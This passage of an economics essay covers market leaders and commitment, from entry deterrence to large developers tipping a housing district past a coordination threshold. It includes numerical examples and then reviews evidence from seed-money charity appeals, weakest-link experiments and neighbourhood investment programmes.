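| Free entry, five Cournot firms | 75 | €25 | 2,813 | 125 | 2,938 |
| Leader that keeps rivals out | 61.7 | €38.28 | 1,904 | 1,546 | 3,450 |

The leader earns most by keeping everyone out, since letting followers in would give it a profit of at most about €810. Compared with free entry, its commitment raises welfare by €512, because society saves four entry costs, worth €800, and loses €288 from buyers getting less. Buyers lose €908, however, and the leader gains that amount plus the €512. Buyers are still better off than under a monopolist that faces no threat of entry, so the choice of comparison matters here too. *What's So Bad About Concentration?* points out that standard models with free entry consistently predict too many firms, and therefore suggests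 worrying more about too little concentration than about too much. That conclusion depends on giving a euro of monopoly profit the same weight as a euro of savings for shoppers.

The leader's threat has to be believable. In 1977, Michael Spence proposed that an established firm could build more capacity than it needs and keep some idle for use against an entrant. Suppose the whole €10 per unit goes to building capacity, and running it costs nothing. A firm that builds 61.7 units of capacity and keeps every rival out would then sell only 50. Welfare would be about €2,933, slightly lower than with free entry, and buyers' surplus only €1,250. The welfare gain in the table therefore depends on the leader actually selling its 61.7 units.

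Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that a sensible entrant would ask how much of its capacity the established firm would want to use after entry. In this example, if both firms choose their output in the ordinary Cournot way after entry, the established firm makes 36.7 units rather than 61.7, and the entrant makes 26.7. The entrant earns €711 before paying its €200 entry cost, so it enters. Capacity alone would keep it out only if entry cost more than €711. To hold its output at 61.7 units, the established firm would need a stronger commitment, such as contracts to deliver that much or a plant that is very costly to slow down.

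### When followers still enter

Keeping every rival out pays in that example because the leader can expand at a constant cost of €10 per unit. If its marginal cost rises with output, it may prefer to leave room for followers. Suppose making x units costs ½x² euros, so the xth unit costs about x euros, and entry costs €150. Under Cournot competition with free entry, eight firms each make 10 units, the price is €20, and no firm earns a profit after paying to enter.

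If one firm commits first, followers still enter until they just break even, which happens at a price of €20 whatever the leader does. The leader therefore treats the price as fixed and expands until its marginal cost reaches €20, at 20 units. Six followers enter and make 10 units each.

Total output is still 80, and buyers pay the same. Society saves one entry cost of €150, but production costs rise by €100 because the leader's extra units cost more to make, so welfare rises by €50. The concentration index rises from 1,250 to about 1,563. Ino and Matsumura found that welfare and concentration both rise under free entry, whether leaders choose their output before or after followers enter. In an earlier version, they added that leadership is more likely to be beneficial the longer it lasts. In their models, free entry prevents a single leader from lowering welfare by making production uneven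 across firms.

The result assumes that a fraction of a firm can enter. If only whole firms can enter, the leader can keep the sixth follower out by making slightly more than 20 units. The price then rises to €22.86 and buyers lose about €225, but total welfare still rises.

### Etro's case for market leaders

Federico Etro concluded from models of this kind that if other firms can enter freely, a leader competes aggressively, and a high market share is a sign of tough competition. Maçi and Žigić (2008), in *Competition Policy and Market Leaders*, extended his argument to firms that sell somewhat different products and also spend money on research. In their model, total output, total research and followers' prices are the same with or without a leader, and the leader charges less than the followers. Fewer firms enter, so buyers have fewer varieties, but the leader's lower price more than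 makes up for that.

They applied this to the European Commission's decision to make Microsoft license technology to its competitors, which the Commission expected to increase innovation across the industry. If the authorities take away a firm's leadership, the number of firms doesn't change at first. The others expand by less than the former leader cuts back, so total output and research fall. Competitors earn profits again, and buyers are worse off. In the long run more firms enter and total research recovers, but it doesn't exceed its original level.

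Etro's case relies on conditions that an actual leader may not meet. His result about lower prices assumes that the leader prefers to let followers in, and Maçi and Žigić acknowledge that keeping everyone out becomes more profitable as products become more alike. Buyers may then lose, as they did when the leader committed to 61.7 units. Etro's model also takes leadership as given. A firm that became the leader by buying its rivals has already reduced competition, and if software users all want the same system as their friends and colleagues, a newcomer cannot enter just by paying a fixed cost. Etro and two coauthors found that leaders in markets with free entry spend more on research than their followers. This supports his view of how such leaders behave, but doesn't show which real markets have free entry.

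There can also be too few followers. Mukherjee studies a leader with lower costs than its followers, who decide whether to enter before the leader sets its output. Suppose buyers take Q units at a price of €(100 − Q), the leader produces at no cost, and followers pay €20 a unit and €15 to enter. One follower enters, and the leader makes 60 units. A second would earn only €11 before its entry cost, so it stays out. If it did enter, the leader would make 70 units, because each extra unit displaces more rival output when there are two followers, and welfare would be €229 higher. In a market like this, an authority that limited entry to avoid wasteful duplication would reduce welfare. The case for encouraging entry is stronger still if the leader is foreign and the authority counts only domestic gains.

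## Commitment that carries a market past a tipping point

A leader who commits to producing more cement or charging more for coffee moves the market to a similar outcome. Some markets can settle in either of two very different states with the same people, costs and technology, and a large enough commitment can rule out the worse one.

### Coordination failure

A slump can last because each firm produces little while the others do, even though all of them would earn more if all produced more. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out when this can happen. In their game, many identical players each choose how much effort to make. There is a spillover if others' effort changes a player's payoff, and strategic complementarity if more effort by others makes it best for the player to make more effort too.

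Suppose that when everyone else works one hour more, a player's best reply is to work half an hour more. A rise in effort then dies out, and there is only one level at which no player wants to change. If the best reply over some range is to work two hours more, a small rise or fall in that range leads to further changes in the same direction, until the group settles at either a high level or a low one. Several equilibria are possible only if replies rise at least one for one somewhere. Weaker complementarity still magnifies shocks. With the half-hour reply, an event that makes every player want to work one more hour, before they respond to each other, leads them all to work two more.

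Spillovers determine which equilibrium is better. If each player gains from the others' effort, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most effort. A group in an equilibrium with less effort has a coordination failure, because nobody gains by working harder alone. Even the best equilibrium usually has too little effort, since each player ignores the benefit to the others. Cooper and John discuss an exception, a model by John Bryant in which output depends on whoever contributes least. In that model, any common level of effort up to some limit is an equilibrium, and the highest is efficient.

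### The big push

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that poor countries can fail to industrialise because one factory cannot sell enough in a country of craft workers, even though many factories could sell to one another's workers. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny turned this idea into a model in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). The following example uses invented numbers to show how the model works.

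People divide their spending equally among many sectors, and there are 100 workers for each sector. A craft worker makes one unit, which sells for 1. A factory needs 20 workers to set up, and each additional worker makes two units. It charges 1 per unit, because craft producers would take its customers if it charged more. Factory work is unpleasant, so factories pay a wage of 1.5, while crafts pay 1.

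If only one sector builds a factory, the factory sells 100 units but needs 70 workers, whose wages total 105. It would lose 5, so nobody builds one. If every sector builds a factory, each has 80 workers left after the set-up, and they make 160 units. Wages come to 150, so each factory earns 10. Having no factories and having one in every sector are both stable outcomes. The tipping point is half the sectors, because once more than half have factories, incomes are high enough for the rest to profit from building them too.

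The lone factory loses money even though it helps everyone else. Its 70 workers earn 35 more than they did at their crafts, so after its loss of 5, spending in the country rises by 30. The owner cannot collect that benefit. Murphy and colleagues show that the benefit depends on the wage premium. If factories paid the craft wage, they would add to one another's sales only through their profits, and a factory that lost money would shrink everyone's market. With these numbers, a lone factory and a full set would then break even at the same set-up cost, 50 workers, so the economy would have only one outcome. With the premium, a lone factory breaks even at a set-up cost of about 17 workers and the full set at 25, and the trap exists at set-up costs between the two.

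Pushing a market past its tipping point does not always raise welfare, because the conditions that create two equilibria do not determine which one is better. In another version of the model, factories use up labour in one period and save it in the next. This is efficient if prices are close to cost in the first period and well above it in the second. If markups are larger in the first period, factories draw workers away from goods that people value well above cost, and the industrial outcome can have lower welfare than the craft one.

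A large commitment can also fail to tip a market. Murphy and colleagues describe a railway that factories need before they can sell their goods. If each factory is profitable only when the others are built too, the railway may open with no customers and become a "white elephant". They conclude that a subsidy for the railway may have to come with a plan for getting enough users to invest. One big user can also solve the problem, as coffee growers did in Colombia in the 1880s.

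### A housing market with two stable outcomes

The players in Rangan's housing district are builders. People will pay more to live in a denser district because it supports more shops, buses and services.

Take a district with 1,000 sites, and let S be the share of them with a home. A home sells for

0.24 + 2S² − S

million euros. The term 2S² is what buyers will pay for density, and −S is there because selling more homes means finding buyers who value them less. Building costs run evenly from zero on the easiest site to €600,000 on the hardest. (The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the price differences are far larger than in a real district.)

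Rangan writes the price as P(S,S) because S affects it through both the number of homes for sale and the density that buyers enjoy. G(c) is the share of sites that cost c or less to build on. The response curve G(P(S,S)) therefore gives the share of sites worth building on if builders expect a total of S.

| Homes that builders expect | Price | Sites worth building on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €160,000 | 267 |
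| 200 | €120,000 | 200 |
| 400 | €160,000 | 267 |
| 600 | €360,000 | 600 |
| 700 | €520,000 | 867 |
| 1,000 | €1,240,000 | 1,000 |

Builders' expectations come true at 200, 600 and 1,000 homes. If they expect 400, only 267 sites are profitable, so expectations fall and the district slides back to 200. If they expect 700, 867 sites are profitable, and building grows until the sites run out. The outcomes at 200 and 1,000 are therefore stable, and 600 is the tipping point. An outcome is stable if the number of profitable sites there rises by less than one for each extra home that builders expect. At 600 homes it rises by 2.3. Cooper and John found that a market needs a steep response like this to have more than one equilibrium.

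Welfare, measured as before, is 0.24S + 2S³ − 0.8S² billion euros. It is €32 million at 200 homes and €1.44 billion at 1,000 homes. Of the €1.44 billion, buyers get €500 million and builders get €940 million.

### What a large developer's commitment changes

Now a large developer builds first, on the cheapest sites, and everyone sees how many homes it has built. Small builders then decide simultaneously whether to build on the remaining sites. The result depends on which of four ranges the developer's commitment falls in.

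| Homes the developer builds | Total homes that can follow |
|---|---|
| Up to the low outcome (200) | 200 or 1,000 |
| From the low outcome to the tipping point (200 to 600) | Only the developer's own, or 1,000 |
| From the tipping point to the high outcome (600 to 1,000) | 1,000 |
| Beyond the high outcome | Only the developer's own |

In the lowest range, the developer takes sites that small builders would have used anyway, so the possible totals stay the same. In the next range, the old low outcome is no longer possible, but the total can still stay at the number of homes the developer built. At 500 homes, for example, the price is €240,000 and the cheapest remaining site costs €300,000, so a small builder who expects the others to stay out will stay out too. Above 600 homes, small builders profit whatever they expect of one another, and the district fills up. The last range is possible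 only where there are spare sites too expensive for small builders, and this district has none.

Rangan proves that the developer always builds at least as much as the high outcome. The profits in the example illustrate the argument.

| Homes the developer builds | Profit if small builders hold back | Profit if the district fills up |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | €12 million | €236 million |
| 500 | €45 million | €545 million |
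| Just over 600 | Cannot happen | €636 million |
| 1,000 | Cannot happen | €940 million |

Once the developer is past the tipping point, the price will be €1.24 million whether it or a small builder uses the next site. Every site costs less than that, so the developer wants them all. Stopping below the tipping point would leave it with fewer homes to sell, possibly at a much lower price. The developer earns more from 1,000 homes than from any smaller commitment, even if the small builders then respond in the way that is best for the developer. Rangan therefore doesn't need a theory of which outcome the small builders would choose.

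Unlike the cement leader, the developer cannot profit by holding back supply, because a small builder will use any site it leaves if the price covers the cost. In the basic model the developer ends up building the whole district, so there are no followers to encourage. Followers matter when the developer cannot afford to build everything.

### Where the welfare gain comes from

The large developer changes only which equilibrium the district reaches. Rangan points out that the sites, building costs and sale prices are the same as if small builders had reached the high outcome by themselves. So the gain is €1.408 billion if the district would otherwise have stayed at 200 homes, and nothing if it would have filled up anyway. If the two cases were equally likely, the expected gain would be €704 million.

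Rangan's model does not give that probability. Some economists obtain a prediction by using a global game, in which players have slightly different information about conditions, which often leaves only one equilibrium. *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) uses one to select among equilibria in a theory of booms and slumps. For an actual district, its history is probably the best guide. The low outcome is a fair comparison if land has stood empty for ten years after the rules allowed building, but not if several builders have just applied for permits.

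Small builders might also solve the problem by moving one after another. Suppose the 1,000 owners decide in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. If the first 999 have built, the last one will. The 999th owner can foresee this, so he builds if the first 998 have. By the same reasoning, the first owner builds and all the others follow. Murphy and colleagues mention a similar argument by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, but think that models with several equilibria capture the problem better. The argument requires every owner to trust the reasoning of all the owners after him, and each to have only one chance to decide. An owner who can wait has a reason to let others go first. Rangan accepts that visible early building could help to undo the low outcome, but leaves open whether it could replace the large developer.

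Even the high outcome usually has too few homes. This doesn't show in our district because it has no sites left, so suppose it has one more, a marshy plot where a home would cost €2 million to build and sell for €1.24 million. The home would also make the district slightly denser, which is worth €4,000 to each of the 1,000 households already there, or €4 million in all. It would therefore be worth €5.24 million to the district, but no small builder would build it, because they could not charge the neighbours for their gain.

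A developer who owns all 1,000 homes would build one more on the plot. The added density raises what buyers will pay for each home by €4,000, and finding one more buyer lowers the price by €1,000, so the developer's other homes gain €3 million in total. The developer would pay up to €4.24 million to build on the plot. Rangan shows that a developer expands past the high outcome whenever density adds more to the price there than the extra supply takes away. If the effect of density is weaker, the developer stops at the high outcome.

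### Is this the theory of the second best?

Rangan calls the welfare improvement "an instance of the theory of the second best", which is true in the loose sense that the developer could not help if the market were already efficient. But in Lipsey and Lancaster's examples, a second departure from efficiency offsets part of the damage from the first, as the duty on olives did for the duty on wine. When the district moves from 200 homes to 1,000, builders still receive no payment for the density they create, and no other condition changes to make up for it.

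The marshy plot is a better example of the second best. The developer spends €2 million on a home that sells for €1.24 million, which breaks the rule that price should cover marginal cost. Welfare rises because the developer is also not paid for the density the home adds, and that distortion works in the opposite direction.

The two kinds of gain need different evidence. To judge an offsetting commitment, we multiply wedges by changes in quantity. At 200 homes, the last home's price just covers its cost, and it gives the neighbours €160,000 of benefit that they do not pay for, so the wedge is €160,000. If the developer builds one of those 200 homes, a small builder builds one fewer, and the formula correctly gives a welfare effect of zero. But the formula doesn't show that a commitment to 601 homes would raise welfare by €1.4 billion. To judge a gain from selection, we need to know where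 the tipping point is, whether the outcome beyond it is better, and how likely the market is to get there on its own.

### How much a leader must be able to build

Few developers can build a whole district, so Rangan considers one with limited capacity. Between 200 and 600 homes, the market can stop at whatever the developer has built, as Rangan's own list of four ranges shows. Rangan is therefore mistaken to write, in the section on limited capacity, that any capacity above the low outcome is enough to trigger the high one.

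A developer who can build only 500 homes may leave the district with 500. Welfare would then be €170 million, better than €32 million but only about a tenth of the way to the high outcome. The proof that the leader always wants to commit also no longer holds, because the developer's profit now depends partly on luck. The developer earns €45 million from 500 homes if nobody follows, but would earn €236 million from 200 homes if the small builders happened to fill the rest.

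A smaller developer may not push at all. If it can build at most 300 homes and expects nobody to follow, it earns €12 million by stopping at 200 but only €9 million by building all 300, because it sells the extra homes for less than they cost. With these numbers, a developer that expects no followers will go beyond 200 homes only if it can build at least about 370.

The correct condition is that capacity must exceed the tipping point. A developer who can build 650 homes will build them all, earn €679 million and leave 350 for small builders. Rangan gives this condition later for public agencies that could play the same role, requiring them to build past the unstable threshold. The difference matters to a city choosing a partner, because a project that looks large beside the existing district can still be too small to tip it.

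### Land, costs and empty plots

The developer in the model gets the 600 sites that are cheapest to build on and pays only for construction. A real developer would also have to buy the land, at a price that depends on what the owners know. In the low outcome, a site is worth €120,000 minus its building cost, or nothing if the cost is higher. A developer who quietly bought those 600 sites at these values would pay €12 million. If the owners knew the plan and expected it to work, each would hold out for €1.24 million minus the building cost, which they could make by waiting and building on the site themselves. The sites would then cost €636 million, which is all the profit the developer would make from building on them. So the small builders have to see the commitment, but the landowners preferably should not see it until the developer has bought the land.

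The model also assumes that a small builder gets every site the developer doesn't build on. If the developer could buy plots and keep them empty, it would sometimes do so where density matters little, because fewer homes mean higher prices. This would restrict output, as in the cement market, alongside the gain from coordination.

Rangan also considers a developer that builds on land outside the common stock of sites, at the same cost for every home. Its homes then add to those of the small builders instead of replacing them, and in our district 134 of them are enough to rule out the low outcome. Suppose the developer can build at most 200 homes, at €2 million each. The district would grow to 1,200 homes and the price would reach €1.92 million, so the developer would lose €80,000 on each home. It therefore doesn't build, although building would raise welfare from €32 million to about €2.3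 billion.

The general result therefore fails in this version, as Rangan acknowledges. The welfare effect is the gain from coordination minus the resources wasted when a developer displaces builders with lower costs. If a private leader would not go first, a public guarantee or subsidy may move the market past the tipping point instead.

### When the marginal buyer cares most about density

Rangan argues that a developer who expands beyond the high outcome never builds past the first best. This is right for the demand curve in our example, because an extra home raises every buyer's valuation by the same amount. The developer then counts the full benefit of density to its buyers, but subtracts the fall in price needed to sell one more home. That fall is only a transfer to buyers, so the developer stops too early. Rangan extends the claim to all demand curves, allowing for a marginal buyer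 (one only just willing to buy) who values density less than the others do, but the marginal buyer may also value it more.

Density works like product quality in an argument Michael Spence made about monopolists in 1975. The price reflects what a change in quality is worth to the marginal buyer, but not what it is worth to those who would have bought anyway. A monopolist therefore chooses the wrong quality whenever the two groups value the change differently, as *Quality and Imperfect Competition* explains.

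Suppose an extra home on the marshy plot is worth €4,000 to the marginal buyer, who wants cafés and frequent trams, but only €2,000 to the average resident, who also likes quiet streets. The price of each of the developer's 1,000 homes still rises by €3,000, so the developer will pay up to €4.24 million to build. Before building costs, the district gains only €3.24 million, which is the new home's price of €1.24 million plus €2 million for the residents. If building costs €4 million, the developer builds and welfare falls by €760,000.

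This happens when the marginal buyer's gain from density exceeds the average buyer's gain by more than the price drop needed to sell one more home. In the example, the gap is €2,000 and the price drop is €1,000. The condition is hard to meet, but it could hold in a neighbourhood that attracts newcomers whose tastes differ from those of its residents.

Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, found the same bias in businesses that connect groups of users, such as payment cards, which serve both shoppers and shops. A platform that maximises profit considers network benefits only to its marginal users. Tan and Wright (2018) corrected Weyl's formulas and showed that they explain a platform's incentive to change its price slightly, but that the total distortion can be very different. The calculation for the marshy plot has the same limitation, because it shows whether the effect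 of one more home is positive or negative, but not how far the district is from its best size.

### Inviting rivals instead

Weyl describes how a platform can avoid coordination failure by charging prices that depend on how many others take part, so that users need not worry about joining an empty network. The large developer cannot do this because homes in a district sell at one market price, but it has the advantage that buyers and builders can see its finished homes.

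Sellers of new technology often lack both tools. In *Network externalities, complementarities, and invitations to enter*, Economides (1996) studies a firm that alone owns a technology whose value grows with the number of users. What buyers will pay depends on the sales they expect. Once they expect a large network, the firm would rather sell less at a high price. Buyers know this, so they don't believe a promise to produce a lot. They expect a small network and pay less.

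The firm can make it believable by letting competitors in. In Economides's model, buyers take Q units at a price of

A − Q + f(S),

where S is the sales they expect and f(S) the extra they will pay for a network of that size. Production costs nothing. The owner of the technology is the Stackelberg leader and its invited rivals are the followers, and in equilibrium actual sales match expected sales. Let A be 100 and f(S) be 0.9S, so that each expected sale adds 90 cents to what every buyer will pay.

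| Firms selling | Total sales | Price | Profit of the technology's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | €90.91 | 8,264 |
| 2 | 231 | €76.92 | 11,834 |
| 5 | 474 | €52.63 | 13,850 |
| 10 | 655 | €34.48 | 11,891 |

The owner does best by giving its technology away to four competitors. They take customers from it, but they also convince buyers that the network will be large. If the network effect were only 0.5S, the owner would do better alone, so the argument applies only where network effects are strong at the margin. If the owner can charge each rival a fixed licence fee, it invites more of them. If the owner can charge only per unit, it charges a fee when each expected sale adds less than €1 to the price and subsidizes its rivals when each adds more.

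Economides uses the theory to explain IBM's behaviour. In 1987 IBM introduced a proprietary design for connecting the parts of a personal computer. Few firms made compatible components, and in 1989 IBM announced that it would license the design free of charge. Some commentators think Sony's Betamax video recorders might have survived if Sony had done the same. Both cases fit the theory, though the products may have failed for other reasons.

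With f(S) = 0.9S, the market has only one equilibrium, so inviting rivals enlarges the network without tipping the market from one equilibrium to another. If the benefit of a network grows faster as it gets larger, the market can have a low-sales and a high-sales equilibrium, as the housing district does. Economides notes in passing that more competitors can then eliminate the low-sales equilibrium, because they raise the amount the industry would sell at any level of expectations. Rangan builds a theory on that remark, in which a leader eliminates the low-sales equilibrium through its own building.

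The owner would not need rivals if it could bind itself to an output before buyers formed their expectations. By committing to 500 units in the example, it could sell them all at €50 and earn €25,000, almost twice its best profit with competitors. Buyers would also do slightly better than with four rivals, since they would get more units at a lower price. Economides therefore limits the case for inviting competitors to firms that cannot commit in another way, such as through binding contracts.

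## Evidence that a first mover can lift a group out of a poor outcome

The housing district and its tipping point come from a model with invented numbers. To test whether a first mover can lift a group out of a poor outcome, researchers need to compare groups that have a first mover with similar groups that don't. The cleanest tests come from charity appeals and laboratory games, where researchers can decide at random who gets a first mover. Evidence from real neighbourhoods is closer to the question but much harder to interpret.

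### Seed money

Before asking the public to pay for something expensive, charities often collect a few large gifts, which fundraisers call seed money. In 1998 James Andreoni published a model of why this might work. Suppose a research centre needs a $3,000 computer, and ten donors would each value its purchase at $500. If nine of them give nothing, the tenth would have to pay $3,000 for a benefit of $500, so he gives nothing either. Nobody giving is therefore a stable outcome, although the computer is worth $5,000 to the group. But if someone has already put up $2,600, any donor gains by paying the last $400, so nobody giving is no longer stable. The seed must exceed $2,500 to have this effect.

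List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this prediction with a real appeal for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They randomly divided 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity into six groups of 500, and wrote to ask each group to fund its own $3,000 computer. The letters differed in how much of the price the centre said it already had (the seed money), and the centre promised half the groups a refund if their appeal fell short. The table combines the refund and no-refund groups at each level of seed money.

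| Seed money per computer | Left to raise per group | Households giving | Average gift | Total gifts, both groups | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15.70 | $581 | No |
| $1,000 (33%) | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26.06 | $1,668 | No |
| $2,000 (67%) | $1,000 | 8.2% | $39.76 | $3,260 | Yes, in both groups |

Total gifts were 5.6 times as high with the largest seed as with the smallest. About 2.2 times as many households gave, and the average gift was 2.5 times as large. The number of gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6 while the number above $20 rose from 13 to 69, so the larger seed did not simply attract people who give a few dollars. The groups with the largest seed succeeded, but they would have ended up about $700 short if they had given only as much as those with the smallest.

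This evidence doesn't show that welfare rose, because seed money can also lead a group to buy something worth less than it costs. Suppose the ten donors in the earlier example valued the computer at only $200 each. If a university office with a budget to spend put up $2,900, some donor would gladly add the last $100, and the group would have a $3,000 computer worth only $2,000 to it.

The seed money and the gifts are mostly transfers, since both went towards the computers. An extra $1,700 of seed brought in only about $1,340 more in gifts per group, so a fundraiser who had to pay for the seed would lose money on it. Printing, postage and labour do use up resources, and they cost more than $5,200 for a campaign that bought two computers. The centre lost over $1,000 on the appeal, which is better than usual for letters to strangers. Charities expect to profit from such letters only when the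 same people give again.

### Commitment or information?

In Andreoni's model, gifts should jump from nothing to enough to buy the computer once the seed passes a critical size. In Florida, gifts instead rose steadily as the seed grew, and in four of the six groups people gave to an appeal that fell far short of its goal.

Donors promised a refund if the appeal fails risk nothing by giving, which in theory already rules out the outcome where nobody gives. Seed money should then add nothing, but increasing the seed from the smallest amount to the largest raised gifts by $1,396 in the groups with a refund and by $1,283 in those without. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore suspect that Andreoni correctly predicted the effect of seed money but was wrong about why it occurs. They find more promise in Lise Vesterlund's theory that donors are unsure how good a charity is and take a large early gift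 as a sign of quality. Some donors may also have taken the seed as a hint about how much to give.

A 2006 appeal by the Bavarian State Opera provides similar evidence. The opera wrote to 22,512 recent ticket buyers, asking them to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Alternative Fundraising Schemes on Charitable Giving in Germany*, some letters mentioned an anonymous donor who had committed €60,000. The average gift in that group was €132, compared with €74 among people who received a plain request, though no larger a share of them gave. *Testing consumer theory*, which describes the same appeal, explains that any extra money could pay for extra workshops. The opera therefore had no target, and the early gift cannot have worked by making one easier to reach. Steffen Huck, who ran the trial, has since reviewed two decades of such work in *Twenty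 Years of Asking*, which reports that announcing a large gift almost always raises more than using it to match donations at a fixed rate, except among the very poor.

Seed money can attract more donors without raising the average gift. Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, in *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, report on letters sent to 24,000 Australian households in 2009. A little-known telephone counselling charity wanted $2,000 for each of several training modules. Half the letters said that a donor would pay $1,000 if the households gave the rest. Among households offered no refund, this raised the share that gave from 0.28 to 0.83 per cent, while the average gift stayed about the same. Where the charity also promised to return donations if it missed the target and any surplus if it exceeded it, the average gift fell from $88 without seed money to $35 with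 it. Donors may have seen less need for a large gift when half the money was already pledged.

None of the twelve Australian appeals reached its goal, so tripling the number of donors paid for no training. Afterwards, two donors who learned that their appeal had failed each offered the whole threshold amount. They evidently cared a great deal once they knew that their own gift would decide whether the training was funded. Andreoni's seed money is meant to create that situation, but people who receive an appeal letter don't know whether their gift will be decisive.

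An early gift that truthfully identifies a good charity can raise welfare by directing money to better uses, even without a coordination failure. But the data from these campaigns cover gifts to only one charity. If donors gave less elsewhere, some of the apparent gain came at the expense of other causes.

### Groups that depend on their weakest member

In a laboratory game, players' earnings can stand in for welfare, because nobody outside the game gains or loses. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link game in 1983 with the story of an island where each citizen maintains the dike on his own land. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so building it higher anywhere else is wasted effort. In experiments, pairs usually cooperate well, but groups of four or more tend to fall quickly to the lowest level of effort.

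Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested whether a first mover can prevent this. At the University of Kent, 108 participants played ten-round games, choosing a number from 1 to 7 in each round. A player earned £0.60, plus £0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus £0.10 times their own number. Everyone earned £1.30 if all chose 7 and £0.70 if all chose 1, and both outcomes were stable. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only £0.10.

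| Group | Average earnings per round | Earnings in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | £0.69 | £0.69 |
| Four players, leader picked at random | £0.74 | £0.83 |
| Four players, whoever chose first led | £0.80 | £0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | £0.87 | £0.89 |

By the last round, having a leader had closed about a quarter of the gap between what groups of four earned without one and the best outcome, but most groups with a leader still did badly. Removing one player helped at least as much as adding a leader. Volunteers did not lead significantly better than people picked at random.

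Cartwright and colleagues attribute this more to the leaders than to the followers. Leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds and chose 1 in about a quarter. When a leader chose 7, followers averaged 5.5, compared with 3.0 for players in groups of four without a leader. The pattern appeared in the first round, before groups had any history, so it doesn't just reflect successful groups having bolder leaders.

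These leaders have less power than the large housing developer. The developer's homes count towards the tipping point whatever anyone else does, but a leader who chooses 7 cannot make up for a follower who chooses 1. If the followers all expect each other to choose 1, that is still their best choice, so the bad outcome remains stable. The leader can only make it seem less likely. In theory, the bad outcome disappears if all the players move one after another and each sees the earlier choices, as the landowners did. Cartwright and colleagues cite two experiments in which groups of three played this way, which reduced coordination failure but did not eliminate it.

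Urging others to act is easier than acting first, and the evidence that it works is mixed. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), a leader read out a prepared statement urging everyone to choose the efficient action. Groups of two then did well, but groups of ten did not. Since pairs usually succeed without any speech, the leaders probably made little difference. The title refers to the players' mistake of crediting or blaming leaders for results that came from group size. It is easy to make the same mistake about a developer who arrives in a district that was about to grow anyway.

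In a 2007 experiment by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, managers could send messages to workers stuck at low effort and change the bonus for coordinating. The messages raised effort more than the bonuses did. An earlier experiment had shown that even a temporary rise in the bonus could move a group out of low effort. But when the gain from coordinating is small compared with the cost of effort, neither messages nor leading by example reliably raises effort in a group that has already settled on low effort, because some members don't follow the leader.

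Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied leaders who knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often gained more from it. Leaders kept their followers' trust by sometimes not recommending an investment that could have been profitable, so staying credible can mean giving up possible gains.

### Neighbourhoods and regions

From 1999 to 2004, the city of Richmond, Virginia, concentrated money for housing improvements in a few neighbourhoods. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Raymond Owens (2010) compared these neighbourhoods with a similar one outside the programme. Land prices rose 2 to 5 percentage points a year faster in the targeted neighbourhoods, even on sites that received no money. They estimated that land values rose by $2 to $6 per dollar spent over six years. Rangan, who builds on their estimates, reports that the spillover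 halves every 990 feet. About a tenth of it is left a kilometre away, so a city that spreads its money thinly may never have enough effect in one place.

The Richmond study is good evidence for a positive wedge, because owners who improve their homes create benefits for neighbours who don't pay for them. Whether the gain in land values is a gain in welfare depends on how much demand the programme drew away from other parts of the region. The study also doesn't show a tipping point. A neighbourhood can have strong spillovers and still have only one stable outcome, in which case the programme improved conditions there without moving the neighbourhood from one stable outcome to another.

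The same researchers' study of Detroit (2017) assumes a tipping point. They fitted a model of the city in which a neighbourhood can stay vacant simply because developers and residents all expect it to. In the model, a government guarantee of development can eliminate that outcome. The calibration shows how large the gains could be if the model is right. It cannot show that a coordination failure keeps Detroit's neighbourhoods empty, since they would look much the same if too few people wanted to live there at prices that cover the cost of building.

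Rangan also compares two cities that relaxed their zoning rules. Yonah Freemark found that allowing denser building near transit stations in Chicago raised property values but did not increase construction over five years. Auckland relaxed its rules on three-quarters of its residential land in 2016, and Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimate that this added about 20,000 homes in five years. Rangan suggests that Auckland crossed a threshold that Chicago did not, and finds it hard to explain the difference by regulation alone.

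However, ordinary explanations seem sufficient. Auckland's reform covered far more land, and the two cities differ in demand, building costs and how easily a developer gets a permit. More importantly, neither case tests the effect of a first mover, because both cities changed their rules for everyone and Rangan identifies no large developer that went first in Auckland and had no counterpart in Chicago. Rangan calls the comparison only suggestive and would prefer to compare neighbourhoods within one city.

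The Tennessee Valley Authority is a better test of a large public investment. From 1933 this federal agency built dams, roads and power lines across a poor region of the American South. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) compared the region with areas where similar authorities were proposed but Congress never approved them. Farm employment grew while the subsidies lasted and then fell back, but manufacturing employment kept growing for decades after they ended, as one would expect if factories attract other factories.

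Kline and Moretti found little evidence of a successful big push when they examined the whole country. The benefit factories get from being near one another grew at about the same proportional rate in sparse and dense places, with no sign of a threshold, so other regions lost what Tennessee gained by attracting factories. National welfare still rose, because the dams and roads themselves raised manufacturing productivity by more than they cost. A study confined to the valley would have counted the relocation of factories as a net gain.

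### How to recognise a tipping point

Rangan suggests looking for sudden jumps in building. In that model, once a large enough developer has committed, small builders should soon follow and the district should fill up rapidly. Steady growth everywhere would count against the theory. The best comparison would be between neighbourhoods in one city that received the same zoning change, only some of which attracted a large early developer.

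A jump in building after a large developer arrives would not by itself show that the developer led others to build. Large developers look for places that are about to grow, so building might have increased anyway. Part of the jump is also the developer's own project. It would help to count only other builders' homes, and to compare the district with one where a similar project collapsed for an unrelated reason, such as the developer's losses in another city.

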